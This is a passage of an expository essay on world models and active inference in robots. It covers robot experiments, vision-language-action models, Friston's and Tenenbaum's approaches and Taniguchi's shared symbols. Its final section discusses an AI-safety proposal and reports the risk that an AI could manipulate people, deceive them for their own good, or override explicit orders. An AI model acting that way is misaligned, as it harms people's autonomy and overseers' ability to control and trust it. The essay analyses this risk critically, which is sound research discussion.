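The failures in the ball experiment are directly relevant to the claims of 2022. Fujii and Murata traced them mainly to bad predictions by the world model. In some trials the robot failed to grasp the ball but still moved as if placing it in the right spot, having predicted that this movement would work.

This system is easier to inspect than many because it can turn each prediction into a picture. One picture showed red balls on both the dish and the pan, although the scene contained only a blue ball. The abstract action was to move a ball from the pot to the pan, which nobody had ever demonstrated with an empty pot. A person checking the plan would notice the two imaginary red balls, but would probably approve a realistic picture of a successful grasp even if the grasp was about to fail.

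Expected free energy does not protect against error here, because the robot calculates it from the same predictions. Its epistemic value measures uncertainty about hidden states within the model, not doubt about the model itself, so a robot can be confidently wrong and fail to ask for help. Even a plan that people can read may be wrong if the model behind it is wrong. The proposal by Da Costa and colleagues that robots should seek advice when uncertain therefore needs an addition, such as a reliable way for the robot to recognise situations unlike its training.

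### Household tasks in simulation

In *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025) applied active inference to longer tasks. They used the Habitat Benchmark, in which a simulated robot with wheels and one arm tidies a house, moves groceries in and out of a fridge, and sets a table. Their robot has a hierarchy of models in which the actions of one level become the preferences of the level below. The top level chooses a skill, such as picking up an apple. The bottom level treats the distance between the hand and its target as a prediction error and moves the joints to reduce it. If the arm can't reach, the robot also moves its wheels to reduce the remaining error. When a grasp fails, a middle level tries again from another direction.

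The robot completed 66.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 54.7 per cent for the best baseline, a set of skills learned through reinforcement learning. The margin was 1.5 points for tidying the house but 21 points for setting the table, which involves a closed drawer and fridge.

The comparison was unequal. The baseline needed 100 million training steps for each of its seven skills, while Pezzato and colleagues tuned each skill by hand over a few episodes and gave their robot the floor map and the state of the drawers and doors. The robot planned its routes with a standard path-finding algorithm. Grasping was simplified for both systems, so that an object within 15 centimetres of the hand snapped to it. The result is useful because it shows that active inference can coordinate a long task when engineers supply much of the knowledge, but the robot did not learn its own world model.

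### Large models in 2026

By 2026 the best-known robot systems were much larger and worked differently. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction in words, and predict the actions the robot should take. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) distinguishes these from world action models, which predict future observations as well as actions.

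In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which is meant to control anything from a tabletop robot to a full humanoid. The July version already worked with several kinds of hand, though unevenly. *Gemini Robotics 2*, a summary of DeepMind's figures by the software vendor eesel AI, gives success rates of 89.6 per cent for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper and 36 per cent for screwing in a light bulb with a five-fingered hand. The company Physical Intelligence has a rival series of models. According to figures in Murata's talk, its π0.6 model could fold laundry reliably without training for that specific task, and fully assemble a box 20 per cent of the time. The paper on its successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), has 87 authors, compared with two for the experiment with the balls and the lid.

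Murata argues that such robots can't explore. They may repeat a failed action because they do not update a belief about what is hidden from them. Murata may be right, but Fujii and Murata did not test a large vision-language-action model. The success rates above come from different robots doing different tasks, so they can't show which approach is better.

The strongest case for world models in 2026 comes from systems that predict video. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) describes a world action model with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Its developers further trained a video model on a large, varied collection of captioned manipulation videos, then added actions. The paper reports that, on real two-armed robots, the model beat its strongest competitor by 18.5 percentage points on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. This large improvement reflects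 the new training videos as well as the design, so it does not show how much the world model itself contributed.

Two other studies come closer to doing so. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compares a baseline that learns only actions with four ways of training a model to predict the future. All four raised success rates on simulated manipulation tasks, including tasks with altered cameras, lighting and layouts, and the gains were larger on longer tasks. A further test showed that learning to predict the future helped more than the extra network capacity that came with it. In *World Action Planner* (2026), the robot tries out actions in a world model before it moves. It did better than a baseline with the same planner, controller and way of proposing actions but no imagined trials, even though the baseline was given a list of common mistakes to avoid.

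These results support the general idea, shared by Friston and Taniguchi, that a robot acts better if it can predict. Neither comparison isolates the effect of an active inference score, so the results do not support expected free energy in particular.

### Learning to predict and learning to act

Robot designers also disagree about whether a robot should learn its world model and its policy separately. Dreamer has one network for predicting how the world changes and another for choosing what to do. Wu and colleagues stop the policy's training from altering the world model, because the system could otherwise earn more imagined reward by making the model's predictions too optimistic.

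Jun Tani, a roboticist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, takes the opposite approach. In the work that Taniguchi and colleagues describe, his robots and others like them learn both at once:

p(xₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

The joint model gives the probability of the next observation and the next action together, given everything the robot has seen and done. Ignoring the next action leaves a prediction of what the robot will see, and ignoring the next observation leaves a policy. The prediction and the policy share what the model learns.

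One argument for sharing is that perception and action depend on each other. A door handle matters to a robot that can pull it, but a model trained only to predict images may represent the wallpaper in as much detail as the handle. One argument for separation is that the same world model can serve several tasks. Separation also makes it easier to predict the effects of unusual actions, whereas a joint model trained on people who always pull a door has little basis for predicting what a push would do.

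However, a separate model will make such a prediction even when it has no relevant data. The imaginary red balls appeared when a world model predicted the result of an action nobody had demonstrated in that situation. Separating the networks does not solve this problem, which comes from a lack of data.

Large systems now use both approaches. DreamZero, the world action model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), generates future video and robot actions together in one network. As the robot moves, real camera images enter the network's memory so that errors in the generated video do not accumulate. But *Video Prediction Policy 2* warns that adding actions carelessly to a video model can badly damage its ability to generalise. *CLAP* (2026) uses a separate video model to choose among actions that existing robot policies propose.

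The navigation system in Murata's talk divides the work in a similar way, with a diffusion policy that proposes plausible movements and a world model that evaluates them. This seems a sensible compromise, because the policy keeps the world model close to actions it was trained on, while the robot can still reject a habitual action whose predicted result is bad. But a robot that considers only familiar movements can't discover an unfamiliar one that works better.

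## Networks, programs and language as forms of world model

Dreamer and the robot that Fujii and Murata built both use neural networks as their world models, and the adjustable numbers in these networks have no individual meaning. Friston, Tenenbaum and Taniguchi agree that a world model should be probabilistic, but they differ on what form it should take. Friston favours explicit models, mostly with discrete states, whose structure the agent learns for itself. Tenenbaum favours computer programs. Taniguchi is more interested in how agents develop shared symbols, which a robot learning alone cannot produce.

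### What stacking cups requires

Taniguchi and colleagues list seven properties that a robot's hidden states should have. The states should be few in number, separate things that vary independently, record how those things are related, and make the effects of actions easy to predict. They should also reflect what is valuable to the robot, be reusable in new tasks, and combine information from different senses.

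Suppose a robot learns to stack three cups from colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image contains 12,288 numbers, but the positions of the cups take only nine. A neural network can learn to compress the image to about nine numbers, but nothing in its training forces it to represent each cup with separate numbers, so moving one cup might change all of them.

This matters when the robot gets more cups. Three cups can form six towers and eight can form 40,320, so a network that has learned each tower as one pattern has learned little that applies to a new one. A model with a separate part for each cup, and one rule for what happens when a cup rests on another, applies to every tower.

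A network trained for one task can also be hard to reuse for another. If the robot's reward depends only on the height of the tower, its network may discard colour, and the robot then can't follow a request to put the red cup at the bottom. Taniguchi and colleagues admit that two of their own requirements conflict here. A state that reflects what is valuable is useful for learning one task, but value changes from task to task.

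Designers can build some of these properties into a network. Taniguchi and colleagues describe one that takes an image of an object and an action, and predicts the action's effect. All its information about the object must pass through a few units that are either on or off. Objects that behave alike get the same on-off code, so cups might share one code and balls, which roll off, might share another. A second program then turns the network's predictions into rules for a conventional planner.

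### Friston's discrete models

In place of a network, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2025), in *From pixels to planning*, build a hierarchy of probability tables. For images, the procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the image into small blocks, describe each block as a mixture of a few typical patterns, and round the amount of each pattern to one of a few levels.
2. Join neighbouring blocks into groups of four, and give every distinct combination in the training images its own state at the next level up.
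3. Repeat until a single group covers the whole image.

Each state has only one parent in the level above, which keeps the tables small. For video, a higher state also determines a short sequence of lower states, so each level changes half as often as the one below it. The same method works for birdsong and jazz piano.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, the model took its structure from 13 examples of each digit, then learned from up to 10,000 images, seeing each once and ignoring uninformative ones. It classified 95.1 per cent of new images correctly. Ordinary neural networks exceed 99 per cent on this test, though usually after many passes through more data. Friston and colleagues emphasise the model's 99.8 per cent accuracy on the half of the images that best fitted it. Most classifiers would also score higher on the easier half, so this figure is not fairly comparable with a network's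 overall score. But measuring how well an image fits the model is still useful, because it could give a robot the warning of unfamiliar situations that Fujii and Murata's robot lacked.

The hierarchy does less well on Taniguchi's list. It can generate an image of a red cup partly hiding a blue one without representing that there are two cups, because it has learned the pattern of pixels along the edge between them. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the finished model can't be used to work out what the scene would look like with the blue cup in front.

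In that paper the designers told the model that neighbouring pixels belong together. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* drops this assumption. Its agent plays a small arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at rows of targets while bombs fall, and it learns in three phases:

- **Structure:** The agent moves at random for 10,000 frames and groups the pixels and other signals that carry information about one another.
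- **Selection:** It plays more random games and records which states follow which. After each game it deletes any state that is costly, or that has no path to or from a reward within 32 steps. This continues until the agent can get from any of 64 rewarded states to any other, which took about 170 games.
- **Play:** The agent works backwards from the rewarded states to find the shortest route to one, and continues to learn as it plays.

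In each of 50 games in the last phase, the agent collected all 11 available rewards and lost nothing. The game allows 258,552 transitions between states, but expert play needs only about 1,000 of them. Friston and colleagues compare this to learning to ride a bicycle without learning all the ways to fall off.

The agent's weakness is that it cannot generalize beyond what it has seen, because its states do not encode distance. Learning what a ball does in one column does not help it predict what a ball will do in the next. When the experimenters stopped the second phase early, at 32 rewarded states, the agent sometimes missed the ball. Friston and colleagues also think the method is "highly unlikely" to learn chess, because it looks for cycles that return to rewarded states and a game of chess ends at checkmate. For a robot stacking cups, the lack of distance information seems the more serious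 problem, since a cup is almost never in exactly the same place twice.

### Choosing an experiment

Sometimes an agent has several models that fit its experience equally well. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) add a term to expected free energy for this case in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*. The agent then counts the information an action is expected to provide about which model is right, as well as about hidden states.

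They test this on a puzzle with three coloured balls, which the agent can look at only one at a time. The agent has to name a colour and is then told whether it was correct. The colour of the centre ball determines which ball has the correct colour: the left ball if the centre is red, the centre ball if green, and the right ball if blue. The agent begins with 81 candidate rules (3 × 3³), because any of the three balls might be the clue, and each of its three possible colours might point to any of the three balls.

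Suppose the balls are blue, red and green from left to right, and two equally likely rules remain. Under one, the left ball is the correct answer, and under the other, the right ball is. Answering "red" would be wrong under both rules, so the agent would learn nothing. Answering "blue" would be correct under only one, so the result would give the agent log 2, or 0.693, nats of information, the same as lifting the lid in the earlier example. The agent keeps testing until one rule is about nine million times as likely as all the others together, then adopts it.

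Seeking information about the rules and their parameters cut the average number of trials needed to find the rule from 28.5 to 19.4. This comparison does not show how much the new term contributed, because it removed both kinds of information-seeking at once. In a single game where Friston and colleagues removed only the new term, the agent still could not decide between two rules after 32 trials.

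The agent's task was easier than it sounds, because the agent already knew everything about the game except the rule, and the researchers' assumptions about what a rule looks like had reduced 2⁴³² possible rules to 81. In one of 64 games, the agent adopted a wrong rule after only six trials, despite the strict threshold.

### Objects in AXIOM

*AXIOM* (2025), by Conor Heins, Toon Van de Maele, Friston and others, introduced a game-playing agent from VERSES, the company where Friston works. The agent addresses the problems of objects and distance by dividing each image into objects and describing each one by continuous quantities such as position. It learns simple rules for how objects move, and adds a new rule when the existing ones can't explain what it sees.

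Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, explain this kind of model with a game of pool. A ball's whole path across the table is complicated, but one simple rule describes its motion on the open table and another describes its bounce off a cushion. The model needs only these two rules and a way to tell which applies. It can then apply what it learns about a ball in one place to the rest of the table.

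In tests limited to 10,000 steps of play per game, AXIOM learned simple games in fewer steps than the deep reinforcement-learning agents it was compared with, including a version of Dreamer. It used no neural network and had at most about a tenth as many parameters as standard models. This is the best evidence so far that Friston's approach can compete with Dreamer, but it comes only from short runs of simple games that VERSES designed. Dreamer has learned to control real robots, which AXIOM has not been shown to do. AXIOM also assumes from the start that the world consists of objects, which suits bouncing balls and cups better than cloth or water.

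### Tenenbaum's probabilistic programs

When a probabilistic program runs forwards, it makes random choices and produces a possible course of events. Running it "backwards" means working out which choices probably led to what happened.

Suppose a robot puts one cup on another and the top cup tips over to the left. The robot wonders whether something heavy is stuck to the cup's left side. A program for this situation might take three steps:

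1. Make the cup lopsided with a probability of 0.2.
2. Choose a placing error of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 centimetres, all equally likely, where negative numbers are to the left.
3. Tip the cup to the left if it is lopsided and the error is 0 or less, or if it is normal and the error is −2.

In 1,000 runs, about 200 cups are lopsided, and 120 of those tip to the left, as do 160 of the 800 normal cups. The robot keeps only the 280 runs that match what it saw. The cup was lopsided in 120 of these, so the probability that the robot's own cup is lopsided rises from 20 to 43 per cent. Practical systems estimate the same probability using faster methods than discarding most of the runs.

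Programs meet the compositionality requirement almost automatically. A programmer writes the rule for placing one cup on another once, and a loop applies it to eight cups as easily as to three. Changing one line, for example to make the table slippery, affects everything that depends on it and nothing else.

Pedro Tsividis, Tenenbaum and colleagues applied this idea to video games in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). Their agent infers a program for each game's rules, then plans by running it. Across 90 games it learned about as quickly as people do. Da Costa and colleagues cite this work alongside AXIOM as evidence that learning explicit structure is efficient.

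The main weakness is that the right program is hard to find, because the number of possible programs grows enormously with their length. Tsividis and colleagues therefore gave their agent two aids that a robot in a kitchen lacks: a specialised language for describing games, and a list of the objects on the screen in place of raw pixels.

Language models can get around part of this problem by writing code. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Lionel Wong, Tenenbaum and colleagues have a language model read a description of a situation and write a small probabilistic program for it. A separate inference procedure then calculates the answer. On stories about invented sporting contests, the results matched people's judgements better than those of a language model working alone. However, the quality of the inference depends on the program. If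 the language model leaves out the possibility that the cup is lopsided, the inference procedure cannot reach that conclusion, whatever the evidence.

Friston's tables resemble Tenenbaum's programs. The 81 rules in the three-ball puzzle are short if-then programs, and Friston and colleagues compare their method to learning logic programs from data. In practice, the two approaches differ in how much the designers supply in advance. A table can represent almost any behaviour but needs an example of each case, whereas a program covers many cases at once if its language suits the problem.

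### Taniguchi's shared symbols

The agents described so far each learn alone, but words have to be shared, because no one else would understand a robot that invented its own word for "cup". Taniguchi's theory of collective predictive coding treats the formation of shared symbols as inference distributed across several agents.

Take two robots, A with a camera and B with a touch sensor, which need a common name w for an object. Each infers its own hidden state from its own observations, and neither has access to the other's. If one robot had both sensors, it would choose names according to

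p(w | z_A, z_B) ∝ p(w) p(z_A | w) p(z_B | w)

where z_A and z_B are the two hidden states and ∝ means "is proportional to". The robots can get the same result by playing a naming game:

1. Both attend to the same object, and each infers its hidden state.
2. Robot A proposes a name, drawn from its own belief p(w | z_A).
3. Robot B compares the proposal with the name it currently uses. It accepts with a probability of p(z_B | proposed name) / p(z_B | current name), or always if this ratio is above 1.
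4. The robots adjust their models to fit the names they now use, swap roles and move on to another object.

Suppose A's camera gives "cup" a probability of 0.6 and "bowl" 0.4, while B's touch reading has a probability of 0.5 if the object is a cup and 0.2 if it is a bowl. If B says "cup" and A proposes "bowl", B accepts with a probability of 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 per cent. If B says "bowl" and A proposes "cup", B always accepts. With these beliefs held fixed, repeated rounds lead B to use "cup" 79 per cent of the time. A single robot with both sensors would calculate the same probability, since 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.30, 0.4 × 0.2 is 0.08, and 0.30 / 0.38 is 0.79. A's proposals reflect its evidence and B's acceptances reflect its own, so neither robot needs access to the other's internal state.

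There is some evidence that people behave this way. When Ryota Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues had pairs of people play a naming game, the acceptance formula predicted their decisions better than the alternatives the researchers tried. But naming objects is a small part of language. The game has no grammar, and it assumes that both players attend to the same thing and propose names honestly. The formula also doesn't account for people using words to persuade and mislead.

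### Language models and bodies

The theory extends from two robots to a whole society. On this view, a language is a set of symbols that many people have adjusted until it fits what all of them see, feel and do. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi and other colleagues propose that a large language model is a collective world model. Text consists of symbols that people chose because of their hidden states, which came from their senses. A network that learns to predict the text therefore learns something about the world that shaped it, without perceiving that world directly.

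This hypothesis conflicts less than it seems to with the view, common in Taniguchi's own field, that understanding needs a body. Under the hypothesis, understanding still depends on bodies, but they belong to the people who wrote the text. The hypothesis also implies that a language model's knowledge should be good on things people often write about, such as hot cups burning fingers, and poor on things they rarely write down, such as how hard to squeeze a paper cup.

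A language model trained only on text is not a robot's world model by the survey's definition, because it cannot infer a hidden state from the robot's own camera and touch sensors. Taniguchi and colleagues call combining language models with robots' world models an important challenge. A robot could learn from the language model that cups usually go in cupboards, and learn from its own hand how to hold one. Whether the language model on its own "understands" cups depends mostly on whether "understanding" requires first-hand experience, which the hypothesis does not settle.

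### Learning what other people want

People are part of a robot's world, so a complete world model would include them and what they want. Da Costa and colleagues, whose co-authors include Friston, propose to make AI safe on this basis. Their argument has four premises:

- An agent's preferences are part of its world model, because in active inference it expects the outcomes it prefers.
- An agent's well-being is the log probability that its model gives to what it experiences, and harm is the negative of this, which is its surprise.
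- An AI can learn another agent's world model from what that agent observes and does.
- An AI that prefers others to suffer little harm, and chooses actions by expected free energy, will act cautiously. It will avoid actions that risk serious harm and ask questions when it is unsure what someone wants.

They illustrate the proposal with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They recast the first law, which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, as a preference for low surprise in others. Obedience and self-preservation should then follow, because people are surprised when a robot disobeys them, and a broken robot can't help anyone.

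The second premise seems odd at first, because a welcome visitor is surprising and someone with a chronic illness may predict tomorrow's pain accurately. An AI that only reduced surprise might keep an elderly person at home, where nothing unexpected happens. This is the dark-room problem again, applied to the person the AI is helping. Friston would presumably reply, as before, that a person's model expects company and health at a deeper level, so isolation and pain remain surprising. But then the AI has to distinguish what someone merely predicts from what they prefer, so the argument depends on the third premise.

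That premise is the weakest, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour. The robot in the earlier example preferred its goal to anything under the lid, but lifted the lid to find out what was there. A person might instead already know what is under the lid, and have a preference of 0.6 for seeing it and 0.4 for the goal. For this person, lifting the lid scores −log 0.6, or 0.511, and the goal scores the same as it did for the robot, as does lifting the lid. An observer who sees only the choice cannot tell whether it came from curiosity or from a preference for what is under the lid.

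More evidence can distinguish the two. If nothing under the lid changes, the curious agent will prefer the goal after it has looked once, while the other will go back to the lid. The AI could also ask. Da Costa and colleagues make such questions central to their proposal, which gives it an advantage over methods that rely only on observation.

Questions help less when people make mistakes. Someone who leaves home without their keys did not want to be locked out, but an AI that assumes people plan well may conclude that they did. The 2023 survey reports this problem in robots that infer people's intentions by assuming their plans are optimal. An AI could allow for error, but it would need a correct model of how people make mistakes. Any action it could not explain might be either a mistake or an unusual preference.

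Da Costa and colleagues point out that psychiatric researchers already infer patients' models from their choices. This is encouraging, but those researchers use simple tasks and select among a few models they wrote themselves. The three-ball agent likewise had the true rule on its list. If an AI's list lacks the true account of a person's preferences, the AI may become confident in the best of the wrong accounts and stop asking. Fujii and Murata's robot similarly carried on after a failed grasp because its model had predicted success.

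The proposal acknowledges that nobody has yet built an agent that can learn the structure of another agent's world model in the way it describes. It also warns that an AI with a good model of people could use that model to manipulate them. Even a benevolent AI might deceive people for their own good, or override explicit orders if it judged that they would be better off.

For this reason, they would limit such an agent's power to intervene until it understands people's interests better than people themselves do. This restriction is sensible but difficult to lift. To check whether the agent had reached that level, people would have to compare its judgements with their own, and a disagreement could mean either that it understood their interests better or that it had learned the wrong preferences.
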